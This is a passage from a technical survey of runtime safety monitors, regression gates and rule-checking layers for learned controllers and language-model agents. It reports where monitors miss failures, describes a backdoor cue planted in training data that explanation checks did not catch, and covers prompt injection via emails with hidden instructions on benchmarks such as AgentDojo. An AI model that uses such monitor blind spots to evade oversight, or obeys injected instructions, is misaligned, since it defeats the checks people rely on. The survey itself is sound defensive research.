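| 4 | Heavy | 3 of 99 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Heavy | 0 of 99 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 4.3 |
| 6 | Heavy | 3 of 99 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 10.9 |
| 7 | Heavy | 0 of 99 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 54.3 |

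The alarm comes at the seventh image, which is the fourth taken in heavy rain. A single image as unusual as the fourth would be weak evidence, since about one ordinary image in 25 is that unusual.

### What exchangeability guarantees

The limit on false alarms depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Shuffled photographs from one afternoon are exchangeable, but the frames of a video are not, because each resembles the one before. If a new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, whatever score the engineers chose. A badly chosen score therefore cannot push false alarms above the limit, but it can make the monitor miss a real change.

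Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that with video the capital would keep growing even in ordinary driving, so one of their monitors uses only a short sliding window, such as the last ten frames. The other generates several reconstructions of each frame and calculates a p-value for each one, but the reconstructions all share whatever is odd about the frame. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, and the evidence of change rose until the car had passed the sign. Because of such effects, the researchers searched for alarm thresholds that worked well in practice instead of using 1/α, so their false-alarm rates are measurements without a theoretical guarantee.

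Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) explain in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that a fixed calibration set causes a further problem. If the 99 calibration images happen to be slightly less unusual than average, ordinary new images will keep getting p-values that are slightly too low, and the bettor can profit from the error. Ranking each image among all those seen so far avoids this, but after a change the new images join the comparison group and start to look normal. Liu and colleagues build on a method that keeps the calibration set fixed and deducts enough from every bet to cover the likely error. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α + (1 − α)δ, where δ is the chance that the calibration set is worse than the deduction allows for. If α and δ are both 5%, the limit is 9.75%.

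### Tests with rain, painted lines and airport images

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors in 200 simulated runs, 92 of which had rain above 20. Depending on the settings, the monitors raised between zero and two false alarms in the other 108 runs. They detected all 92 changes, with an average delay of 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.04 seconds. At its starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h, the car would travel about 15 to 29 metres in that time.

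These are good results for a fairly easy test. Even with no misses in 92 runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.3% at the 95% confidence level, and the paper reports no separate runs for checking the chosen thresholds. Each run also ended at the alarm, so the test does not show whether a fallback could still have stopped the car in time. The monitor that used 20 reconstructions was too slow, taking about 75 milliseconds per frame when a new frame arrived every 50. The monitor based on distance from a central point took about 2 milliseconds.

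Another experiment used black lines painted on a road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitors detected the attack in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. If the aim was to predict crashes, 36 of the alarms were false.

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos reports a harder test with airport images. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and the monitor had to recognise people as new. It achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.85, meaning that it ranked a random image of the unknown class as more unusual than one from the known classes about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Koutsoukos also proposes weighting the reconstruction error by how much each part of the image affects the component's output, so that unfamiliar details count less if the component ignores them.

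### Changes after a long quiet period

The simple bettor reacts slowly after a long period without change. An ordinary image multiplies the capital by 1 on average, but that average depends on rare large wins, and a typical run of ordinary images reduces the capital by about 18% per image. At the start, two images with a p-value of 0.01 are enough for an alarm. After 1,000 ordinary images, it would typically take 122 such images, because the bettor first has to win back the losses.

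Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial capital among many bettors. A different bettor starts at each image and holds its share in cash until then. The bettor who starts at image 1,001 has only about a 69,000th of the money but has lost none of it. Using the simple bet above, that bettor alone would trigger the alarm after nine images, each with a p-value of 0.01.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. The monitor used an image classifier's uncertainty as its score. With 1,000 calibration images and 8,000 clean images before the change, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with taxed bets. The new method detected 82% of the changes within 100 images and kept its false-alarm rate below 5%. Neither of the older methods they tested detected any changes that quickly. They also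 prove that some slowing is unavoidable, because any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must require stronger evidence over time.

Detection also depends on how much the scores vary in ordinary use. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applied a martingale to models that classify text as safe or unsafe. At one setting, it detected every change for classifiers built on encoders (models designed to represent text) but only 57 to 77% of changes for those built on decoders (models designed to generate text). Detection was lower for the decoder-based classifiers because their scores varied more even without a change. The study compares all new text with one fixed reference set. It does not prove that its limit on false alarms holds under this comparison, so it checks the false-alarm rate by experiment.

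### Monitors trained on degraded data

A monitor can also learn directly which conditions make the component fail. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) did this for a classifier that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy on clear images. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur to 4,110 images and measured the classifier's accuracy for each.

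They then divided the 25 combinations into three bands by accuracy. Accuracy was at least 70% in 15 of them, which they treated as good enough for normal driving. It was between 40% and 70% in seven, where the car would have to slow down, and below 40% in three, where it would have to stop or hand over to a person. A second neural network learned to predict the band from a single image and was right 92% of the time. Always predicting "normal" would have been right 60% of the time.

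This is closer to what a gate needs than a measure of novelty is, because the bands reflect how well the component performs. However, every image in a combination has the same label, whether or not the classifier reads that sign correctly. Even a perfect monitor would therefore permit normal driving in conditions where the classifier misreads up to 30% of signs. The test also favoured the monitor, because the test images had the same levels of haze and blur as the training images, and the random split meant that versions of the same photograph could appear in both sets. The 92% figure does not show how the monitor would perform in snow, or in real fog that covers only part of a sign.

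### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

When a component has a design-time proof, a gate can check whether the proof's assumptions still hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate monitor to estimate the probability that each assumption is true, then combines the estimates into one level of confidence in the proof.

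One of their examples is a simulated car with a weak engine that has to climb a hill within 110 steps. It must first drive up the opposite slope to gain enough speed. They proved that its neural controller succeeds under two assumptions: the starting position and sensor errors lie within certain limits, and the car moves as the equations predict on a gentle hill. In the simulation, the hill was sometimes steeper. If the monitors give these assumptions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives 0.72.

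The product is exact only if the assumptions are independent. Otherwise, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, and the range widens with more assumptions. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the product's error for two assumptions, using a weaker form of independence that was approximately true in their experiments.

The product predicted whether the car would succeed with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. The gain was slight for an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, where the product achieved 0.82 and the separate monitors 0.80 and 0.66. The proof guarantees success when the assumptions hold, but the car may still succeed when they fail, so low confidence in the assumptions is a useful warning only if breaking them usually leads to failure.

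### Unfamiliar inputs and actual failures

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, make the same objection to out-of-distribution detection in general. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the length and mass of the pole. In many of these settings, the pole stayed upright even though the cart's movements were very different from those in training. On average the controller still worked well when the mass changed, but it did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. A gate that rejected everything unfamiliar would also have blocked the controller in cases where it kept the pole upright.

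Learned components can also make errors on familiar inputs. The sign classifier that Vardal and colleagues monitored misread about 2% of clear images, or roughly 80 of the 4,110. A correctly working monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images should not flag these.

Lin and colleagues therefore propose predicting violations of the written specification directly. In one of their tests, a simulated miniature car drives through corridors and must stay at least 0.3 metres from certain points on the walls. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions, speeds and headings from the last five. The monitor takes the shortest predicted distance to a wall, subtracts the required 0.3 metres, and then subtracts a correction based on recent prediction errors. If the shortest predicted distance is 0.42 metres and the correction is 0.15 metres, the result is −0.03 metres, and the negative value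 triggers an alarm.

The correction grows when the true spare distance falls below the corrected prediction too often, and shrinks when this happens too rarely. In the long run it covers 90% of the errors, even if conditions change. This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, does not require exchangeability, but it guarantees coverage only on average over time, not at any particular moment. With the settings Lin and colleagues used, the guaranteed average over T steps is 90% minus 21/T, or 79.5% for 200 steps, the maximum length of a run in this test.

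The monitor also retrains its prediction network on situations where its errors were large. The table shows results for the miniature car and for a race car that must avoid other cars. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, so one minus recall is the miss rate. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Conditions | Prediction only: recall / precision | With correction: recall / precision | With correction and retraining: recall / precision |
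|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature car, training conditions | 0.40 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.56 | Not applicable |
| Miniature car, five laser beams missing | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Miniature car, strong laser noise | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Race car, five other cars instead of one | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

After retraining on the changed conditions, the full monitor predicted at least 94% of violations under them and gave almost the maximum five steps' warning on average, but between a fifth and two fifths of its alarms were false. The middle column is a better guide to its performance when the car first loses five laser beams, and there it missed 44% of violations. The first row also confirms that violations occurred in the training conditions, where a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to raise an alarm.

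Perception still needs its own checks when a monitor predicts violations, because Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and the obstacles. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated runs in heavy rain, the distance network was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. A violation monitor using the same network would have predicted from the wrong distance. A sensible gate for that car would use an input monitor to check whether the distance is trustworthy and a violation monitor to check whether the braking is adequate.

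Robotics researchers are also starting to score monitors on how well they detect failures instead of novelty. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) tests monitors on 600 runs by models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. It measures how well each monitor distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, whether it can still do so on new tasks, and how much of a failed run has passed before it detects the failure. The last measure matters for a gate because it can stop the robot from dropping a glass only if the alarm comes before the drop.

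### The competence envelope

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* combines several of these ideas into two tests, and counts a model as inside its competence envelope if it passes both. The prediction test checks coverage, which is how often the model's set of possible answers includes the right one. The sets are designed to do so 90% of the time. The explanation test checks whether the features that drive the model's decisions have changed from a reference profile.

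The study measured both on 30,066 messages from Telegram channels reporting on a war. A simple model trained on messages from January 2026 predicted which messages people would forward widely. By May its coverage had fallen from 93% to 82%, and the share of answers that were confident but wrong had risen from 2% to 9%. Coverage also fell over several years on Reddit posts about the climate. The explanation test responded mainly to a shortage of training data, which barely affected coverage, so the two tests detect different problems.

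A monitor that did not need the correct answers tracked the model's errors over time, with a rank correlation of 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit. These correlations are based on only a few time periods. The Reddit results cover 2019 to 2023, which suggests five periods, and with five, a random ordering would reach 0.90 or higher about once in 24 attempts.

The study's test of the monitor as a gate is more informative. When the model declined the 30% of Telegram messages it rated riskiest, its error rate fell from 29% on all messages to 23% on the rest. Out of 100 messages, the gate would stop about 13 of the 29 wrong answers and 17 of the 71 right ones, a miss rate of about 56% and a false-block rate of about 24%. Declining messages at random would leave the error rate at 29%, so the gate helps, but it is far too weak to be the only safeguard where errors are dangerous.

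The study also proves that no test of a model's predictions on ordinary data can rule out a hidden flaw, because two models can behave identically on all the test data and differently when a feature absent from that data appears. The researchers demonstrated this by planting a rare cue in the training messages that an attacker could later use to make any message look popular. The attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while coverage stayed at 90% and accuracy on matching test data improved. The explanation measure rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but a gate set at the study's envelope limit of 0.20 would not have raised an alarm. In a similar attack on a small language model, checking explanations on clean text did not reveal the flaw either.

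Other results support checking a component's inputs as well as its stated confidence. In systems that combined several data sources, weighting the sources by confidence was no better than simple averaging when one source failed, because its confidence stayed high. Weighting them by the study's competence measure reduced the error rate on Reddit posts from 45% to 31% when the text was corrupted. The researchers also hypothesised that combinations of problems, such as scarce and mislabelled training data, would increase errors by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they found no significant evidence of this.

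The study also proposes a machine-readable "resilience certificate" that would state whether a model is inside its envelope and what to do if it is not. Outside the envelope, the system would switch to a smaller model, then to an interpretable one, and finally to fixed rules. The study suggests using this approach to assess damaged buildings and bridges in Ukraine. But most of its measurements come from text, so engineers would have to establish the envelope again for satellite images and vibration sensors, using damage that inspectors had confirmed on site.

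## Tests of whether a replacement keeps its predecessor's abilities

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs gives no warning when the inputs stay the same and the component changes. Suppose a company updates its payments assistant. The old version read 900 out of 1,000 invoices correctly, and the new one reads 920. The new version misreads 30 that the old one got right, but correctly reads 50 that the old one misread. Whether it has kept the old version's abilities depends on whether the test compares total accuracy or results on each invoice.

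Exact replay requires the new version to reproduce the old one's recorded successes step by step. The new assistant fails this test on the 30 invoices that it gets wrong and the old version got right, and it would fail on more if it wrote "300 euros" where the old version wrote "EUR 300". An average-score test requires only that the average score not fall by more than a set margin, so the new assistant passes, scoring 92% to the old version's 90%. A bound on the regression rate limits the share of the old version's successes that the new version gets wrong. Here that share is 30 out of 900, or 3.3%, which is too high for a company that accepts at most 1%.

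All three use the predecessor's record instead of a written rule. They are applied once per version, before release, to determine whether the component may run at all.

### How many trials a bound requires

Suppose the new version does worse on a share p of the cases that the old version handled. The chance that n independent trials show no regression is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the same 3/n rule as for failure-free hours of flight:

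(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a regression, the true regression rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a regression, since a replacement with that rate would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing none. A test that allows one regression needs about 475 trials to support the same claim.

Only cases that the old version handled correctly count towards the sample size n. If the old version of a robot succeeds in one attempt out of five, it needs about 1,500 attempts to supply 300 such cases. The trials must also be independent, so 300 photographs of one invoice do not count as 300 trials.

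Chance makes the count harder to interpret. If a component succeeds in 90% of its attempts at every task, a second run of the same component will fail in 10% of the cases where the first run succeeded, which would look like a 10% regression rate. Testers therefore have to rerun the old version as well, to see how much of the apparent regression is noise.

### Replaying past successes exactly

A deterministic simulator removes this noise because the same starting point always leads to the same run. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) used this repeatability in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* to add skills to controllers for simulated humanoid robots without changing recorded successes.

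The base controllers follow a recorded human motion and already recover from many pushes. Each update adds a skill, which is a correction lasting about 0.4 seconds, and an entry rule that determines from the robot's observations when the skill takes over. Freezing the old parameters does not protect the old abilities, because the robot may fall if the new entry rule fires in a situation that the old controller handled well.

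To update a controller, the method first finds a push from which the current controller fails to recover and searches for a correction that works. It then fits a linear entry rule that must fire where the correction helped and stay off in every state of every stored successful run. To pass the admission test, the combined controller must reproduce the new recoveries from its observations alone, without any signal that a push is coming, and replay every protected run exactly. If it fails, the previous controller stays in use.

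A proof by induction shows that this preserves the stored runs, but it doesn't cover any others. The old and new controllers start in the same state. As long as their states match, they receive the same observations, the new entry rule stays off, and the old parts choose the same action, so the simulator produces the same next state for both.

The researchers made two updates on each of four streams, covering two motions on each of two simulated humanoids, CMU and G1. They tuned nothing on the second motion of either humanoid. For each stream, they held out 48 pushes that differed slightly in timing, strength and direction from those used in the updates. They also refitted the final entry rules without excluding the stored successes, to measure any loss caused by the exclusion.

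| Stream | Recoveries, base controller | Recoveries, two updates | Recoveries, no exclusion | Protected runs | Identical without exclusion | Successful without exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU, first motion | 5 | 33 | 46 | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| CMU, second motion | 22 | 38 | 42 | 21 | 10 | 19 |
| G1, dance | 20 | 33 | 35 | 23 | 13 | 23 |
| G1, lunge | 13 | 18 | 21 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 122 | 144 | 83 | 37 | 75 |

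With the exclusion, all 83 protected runs replay exactly. Without it, 37 would still have been identical, 38 would have taken a different course but still succeeded, and eight would have failed. Li and colleagues report that 46 of 83 were held identical because they count only the runs that would have changed without the exclusion.

This protection prevents 33 recoveries from withheld pushes that the same skills would otherwise have achieved, but it saves 11 other withheld recoveries and the eight protected runs. On the 192 withheld pushes alone, the net loss is 22 recoveries. The balance differs widely between streams. On the first CMU motion, the exclusion prevented 13 recoveries and saved no successes. On the G1 lunge, it prevented nine but saved six withheld recoveries and six protected runs.

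To check whether they had excluded more than necessary, the researchers refitted the entry rules using only the stored runs that would otherwise have changed. This left 53 to 84% of the excluded states in place. It recovered none of the loss, because the entry rule would never have fired in the runs they could leave out. The study tested only linear entry rules, so a better way of choosing when to act might still reduce the loss.

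The updates added 62 recoveries and lost none of the 60 that the base controllers already achieved. Even with 60 independent cases, the true regression rate could be about 5%. It could be higher here because the pushes clustered around eight centres, so the cases were not independent. One intermediate G1 controller did lose a recovery, which the next update restored. That loss violated the experiment's original criterion, which the researchers later relaxed.

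Two repetitions of the G1 dance stream stalled after one update. An update may target only pushes from which neither the base controller nor the current controller can recover. So if an update makes the controller fail on a push that the base controller can handle, later updates may not target that push.

All of this took place in simulation. On a physical robot, motors and sensors vary from run to run, so engineers would have to accept replay within some tolerance, and the induction would no longer hold.

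### Average scores and margins

Exact replay also works poorly for language models, because a good answer can take many forms. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (Schröder, 2026) used average scores instead. The study trained two small language models, over three successive generations, to edit files with the text editor Vim, and a program checked every edited file. A candidate could replace the current model only if it did significantly better on new tasks held out from its training. It also had to show no significant loss on the held-out tasks of each earlier generation, and its pass rate on those tasks could not fall by more than 5 percentage points.

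All six comparisons on earlier tasks met this retention rule, with differences from −2.66 to +6.70 points. Schröder nevertheless calls retention inconclusive, because the rule was applied only to the measured difference. Showing that no loss exceeds the margin requires the whole 95% interval to lie above −5.

In the worst comparison, the third generation of the larger model passed 49 of 188 attempts and its predecessor passed 54. If all attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the change in pass rate would run from about −12 to +6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a loss more than twice the permitted 5 points. Even with equal scores, each model would have needed about 620 independent attempts to raise the lower end of the interval to −5.

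Each model tried every task four times, so the attempts were not independent either. The records show how many attempts passed but not which task each one belonged to. In one comparison, a model passed 11 attempts and its reference passed none. If the 11 passes came from 11 different tasks, a sign test over tasks gives a p-value of 0.0005, which is strong evidence of improvement. If they came from three tasks, the p-value is 0.125, which is weak evidence. The models from these runs no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the measurements with better records.

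Where the study did record results by task, it found support for retention. On 228 hand-written exercises, one first-generation model passed 378 of 912 attempts, compared with 138 for the untrained model. It did better on 120 exercises but worse on 16. Some of those losses may be due to chance, since each exercise had only four attempts, but the average would hide them even if all were real.

An average success rate over many tasks can hide the complete loss of one ability. In *Compounding Physical RSI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) blend the weights of an old and a retrained robot controller in various proportions, test the blends on 42 simulated tasks and promote the one with the best overall result. Their final controller led the benchmark with a success rate of 20.7%. If success on one task dropped from 42% to zero, the average would fall by only one percentage point, which small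 gains on other tasks could offset. Yang and colleagues describe no minimum score for individual tasks and leave tests of each part's contribution to future work, so the benchmark result does not show how many old abilities survived.

Permitted losses can also accumulate. Schröder's rule compares each candidate with the current model, so four updates could in principle each lose 5 points on the same tasks, for a total loss of 20. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would prevent this.

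### Promotion, shadow runs and rollback

Conventional software has long had versioning, staged releases and rollback. The check that decides whether a new version is released can often be a unit test, which returns the same result every time. For a learned skill, that check has to estimate performance from a limited number of runs, so it will sometimes reject good versions and accept bad ones.

Qin and colleagues measured both errors in their study of robots that keep learning after release. Their promotion gate ran the candidate and the current version for 30 episodes each on a simulated two-armed task. It promoted the candidate if its mean reward was no more than 10% below the current version's. To test the gate, the researchers added random noise to the parameters of 12 candidates, three in each of four runs, and the gate rejected all 12.

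That was an easy test, because the researchers had chosen enough noise to reduce the reward by well over 10%, and the measured losses were between 16 and 36%. The gate's rejections of candidates without added noise are more informative. It rejected 22.5% of them overall, with none rejected in two runs and 40 and 50% in the others. Some of these candidates may have deserved rejection, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

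In a separate test, the researchers released every candidate and relied on rollback, which restored the previous version when the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. Rollback caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never triggered on an undamaged one. All three misses came from the same run, where the drops in reward stayed just inside the 15% limit. Further tests confirmed that milder damage went undetected. A promotion gate is the better first defence because it can stop a bad version before the robot uses it, whereas rollback begins only after performance has dropped.

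A related study, *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), adds more checks before release. The first stage checks whether other software can still call the skill, whether existing permissions cover it, whether its behaviour has become less stable, and whether the system can still stop it and reload the old version. The candidate then runs in an isolated sandbox. Next, it goes through a shadow run, in which it receives the same live inputs as the current version but controls nothing.

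In simulation, the first checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 harmless ones. The researchers built the faulty candidates to represent the kinds of fault their checks look for, so this result does not show how the checks would handle unexpected faults. Some of the six that passed fell just short of a threshold, including one that raised the anomaly rate by 0.04 when the limit was 0.05. Shadow runs revealed 40% of the problems found before release, including unstable retries that the sandbox missed.

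In a shadow run, the current version controls the robot, so the candidate receives only situations that the current version creates and is not tested in closed loop. If the candidate would have gripped a cup differently, the run cannot show whether the cup would have slipped.

Over six rounds of updates, the full set of checks prevented every unsafe activation. Without them, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% in the final round. Task success was 65.5% with no updates, 72.9% with unchecked updates and 67.4% with checked ones, so the checks preserved only about a quarter of the average gain. However, results varied so much between runs that the difference between checked and unchecked updates could be due to chance. The study estimated the value of most individual stages by recalculating outcomes from the full system's records, and reran only two variants to test those estimates.

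Rollback succeeded in about 80% of the trials in which conditions changed after release. A company that relies on rollback should therefore test it like any other fallback, under changed conditions as well as the original ones.

### Improving on a baseline from fixed data

Sometimes engineers cannot try out a replacement at all before release and have only records of the old controller at work. Safe policy improvement is a family of methods for this case. Let ρ(π) be the expected total reward of a controller π, with later rewards counting for less, and let π_b be the existing controller, called the baseline. The aim is to find a new controller π for which

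P(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is an average-score test with margin ζ, but a proof about the training method provides the assurance before the new controller has run.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build on a method that copies the baseline where data are scarce. If the records contain an action in a given state no more than N times, the new controller chooses that action there as often as the baseline did. It can shift its remaining choices in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded more than N times.

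Copying preserves the baseline's faults too, so the method assumes that the baseline is safe. Galesloot and colleagues remove this assumption by calculating a robust shield from the same records, which blocks any action that exceeds a risk threshold under the worst probabilities in the estimated ranges. After n observations of an action, the range for each possible next state extends on either side of the estimate by

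√(ln(2/δ_T)/(2n)),

where δ_T is the permitted chance that this particular range is wrong. With δ_T = 0.001, 380 observations narrow the range to plus or minus 10 percentage points, while three leave the probability completely open. The shield applies to the baseline as well, whose blocked choices the method redistributes among the permitted actions.

The researchers prove that, with a chosen level of confidence (90% in their experiments), every permitted action meets the risk threshold if the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. The proof requires engineers to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and it requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. Where a state has none, the shield permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds. Like the δ-shield, this shield does not limit the risk of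 a whole run.

The guarantee of improvement also changes, because improvement is now measured against the baseline with the shield added. If the shield blocks a useful action that the original controller used, the replacement can meet the guarantee and still perform worse than the original.

Each experiment ran 1,000 times on four simulated problems. With little data, the shielded methods usually had better average and worst-case results than unshielded ones. In the largest problem, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. With enough data, results were generally similar. N was only 3 or 7 in these tests, far below what a tight guarantee of improvement would require, so the evidence for better performance comes mainly from the experiments.

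### Neural networks in place of the ACAS Xu tables

Inheritance can be much easier to test when the predecessor is not a learned component. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original version uses a set of tables to select one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn. The tables are too large for the memory of older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives their size as over 2 gigabytes, and Pagetti (2023) gives 4 gigabytes. A set of 45 small neural networks that approximate the tables needs about 3 megabytes.

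The networks approximate the tables least well in the states where accuracy matters most, those that require an avoidance manoeuvre. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the networks agree with the tables in only about 57 to 70% of these states. Average accuracy can hide this. If 90% of states needed no manoeuvre, a network that was right in 99% of those and only 60% of the rest would still be about 95% accurate overall.

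In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that keeps the parts of the tables that the networks do not reproduce reliably. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how this "safety net" works at runtime. The system first checks whether the current situation falls inside any of its stored boxes, each covering a range of inputs. If it does, the system returns the table's advisory. Otherwise it uses the network.

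Here the tables already record the predecessor's behaviour in full, so they can serve as a declared specification. Before release, engineers can compare the hybrid with every case in the tables and store a box wherever the network disagrees, so they do not need to estimate a regression rate from 300 trials. The 2026 study uses this approach to build a certification argument for the standard on learned components that SAE and EUROCAE are still developing.

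The hybrid keeps the tables' shortcomings along with their strengths. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* notes that the networks improve on the tables in one respect, by alerting the aircraft earlier. A safety net that enforces exact agreement with the tables would remove these earlier alerts.

A neural network may not be the best way to save memory if the goal is to match the original table exactly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* explores a data structure that can merge repeated parts of a table without changing any entry. If engineers can make the compressed table small enough, the aircraft won't need the neural networks or the safety net.

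## Benchmarks of rule-checking gates for language models and agents

The ACAS Xu tables record the predecessor's behaviour so completely that fixed code can check a replacement against them. A language-model agent usually gets its instructions in prose, such as a company policy, a tool's manual or a user's request. Someone has to turn that prose into explicit rules before fixed code can check the agent's outputs. The code can then apply the rules while the model generates text, before a tool call runs, or before the system accepts a task as complete.

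### Masking tokens during generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding puts a gate before this pick. The gate sets to zero the probability of every token that would break a grammar and rescales the others to add up to 1.

Suppose the payments assistant is filling in the amount of a transfer, which the grammar defines as a whole number of dollars.

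| Next token | Model's probability | Fits the grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Minus sign | 0.06 | No | 0 |
| about | 0.04 | No | 0 |

The method allows a token if the text can still be completed validly after it, much as a shield allows an action if safety can still be maintained after it. The same method can enforce a programming language's type system, for example by masking the name of a text variable where a function needs a number.

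Masking guarantees that an output has a valid form, but not that its content is correct, since 250 and 520 are both valid amounts. It can also distort the probabilities of the valid outputs. Suppose an action field permits only "pay_now" and "ask_user", but the model's most probable output is "pay_later". The model gives the token "pay" a probability of 90% and "ask" 10%, and the mask allows both because each can begin a permitted value. After "pay", the model gives "_later" 99% and "_now" 1%, but the mask removes "_later". The assistant therefore writes "pay_now" 90% of the time. If the software instead discarded invalid outputs and started again, it would get "ask_user" about 92% of the time, because 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92.

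Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, consider hard constraints of this kind suitable for output formats but brittle for whole procedures, because in a conversation users change their goals and evidence can arrive in several valid orders.

### A rule language for tool calls

A tool call is easier to check than free text because it has a name and typed arguments. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules about such calls. The assistant's daily cap could look like this:

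```
rule @daily_cap
trigger transfer
check would_exceed_daily_cap
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. Here it is the moment before a transfer runs, but it can also be a change in the environment or the end of a task. The check lists conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or report the violation to the language model and have it generate an alternative, in which case the outcome depends on the model again.

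Most of the effort in writing this rule goes into the Python function would_exceed_daily_cap. AgentSpec gives such functions the user's request and the history of the current run, so this one has to get the day's total from a record kept elsewhere. A rule on personal data would be just as short, but it would need a learned model to judge whether its condition is met.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 750 requests for risky code, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In another 58 cases, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the request had asked for. If those 58 are excluded, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Coverage was uneven, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in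 the category of side-channel weaknesses, which leak information indirectly.

The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task in ten categories, including some that it had completed more than half the time without the rules. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, which is negligible for agents that need 10 to 25 seconds per task.

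### Permissions and contracts

AgentSpec allows an action that no rule matches, whereas Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks it. A Progent policy consists of "allow" and "forbid" rules for particular tools, with conditions on the arguments, and the forbid rules take precedence. For example, a rule could allow transfers when the recipient is the plumber and the amount is at most $500. These conditions refer only to the current call, so they cannot cap the day's total. To keep that total within $500 after a $300 payment, someone or something would have to lower the limit to $200.

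A language model can do this, because Progent has one write the policy from the user's request and update it as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, an SMT solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If so, the new policy only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. Lowering the plumber's limit to $200 would pass automatically, but restoring it to $500 would need approval. An email containing hidden instructions may cause the model to propose a new permission, but that permission would still need approval before taking effect.

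On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with such hidden instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's usefulness. On ASB, another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the policies, without help from the guarantee about expansions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so approval need not take much of a user's time.

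A contract layer applies similar checks to each call to the language model itself. The programmer specifies types and conditions for the input and output, and when an output fails, the layer tries to steer the model towards a valid one. Success is probable but not guaranteed, because every retry may fail too. Two models that satisfy the same contract are interchangeable with respect to that contract, but the new model may lack abilities that users relied on in the old one and never wrote down.

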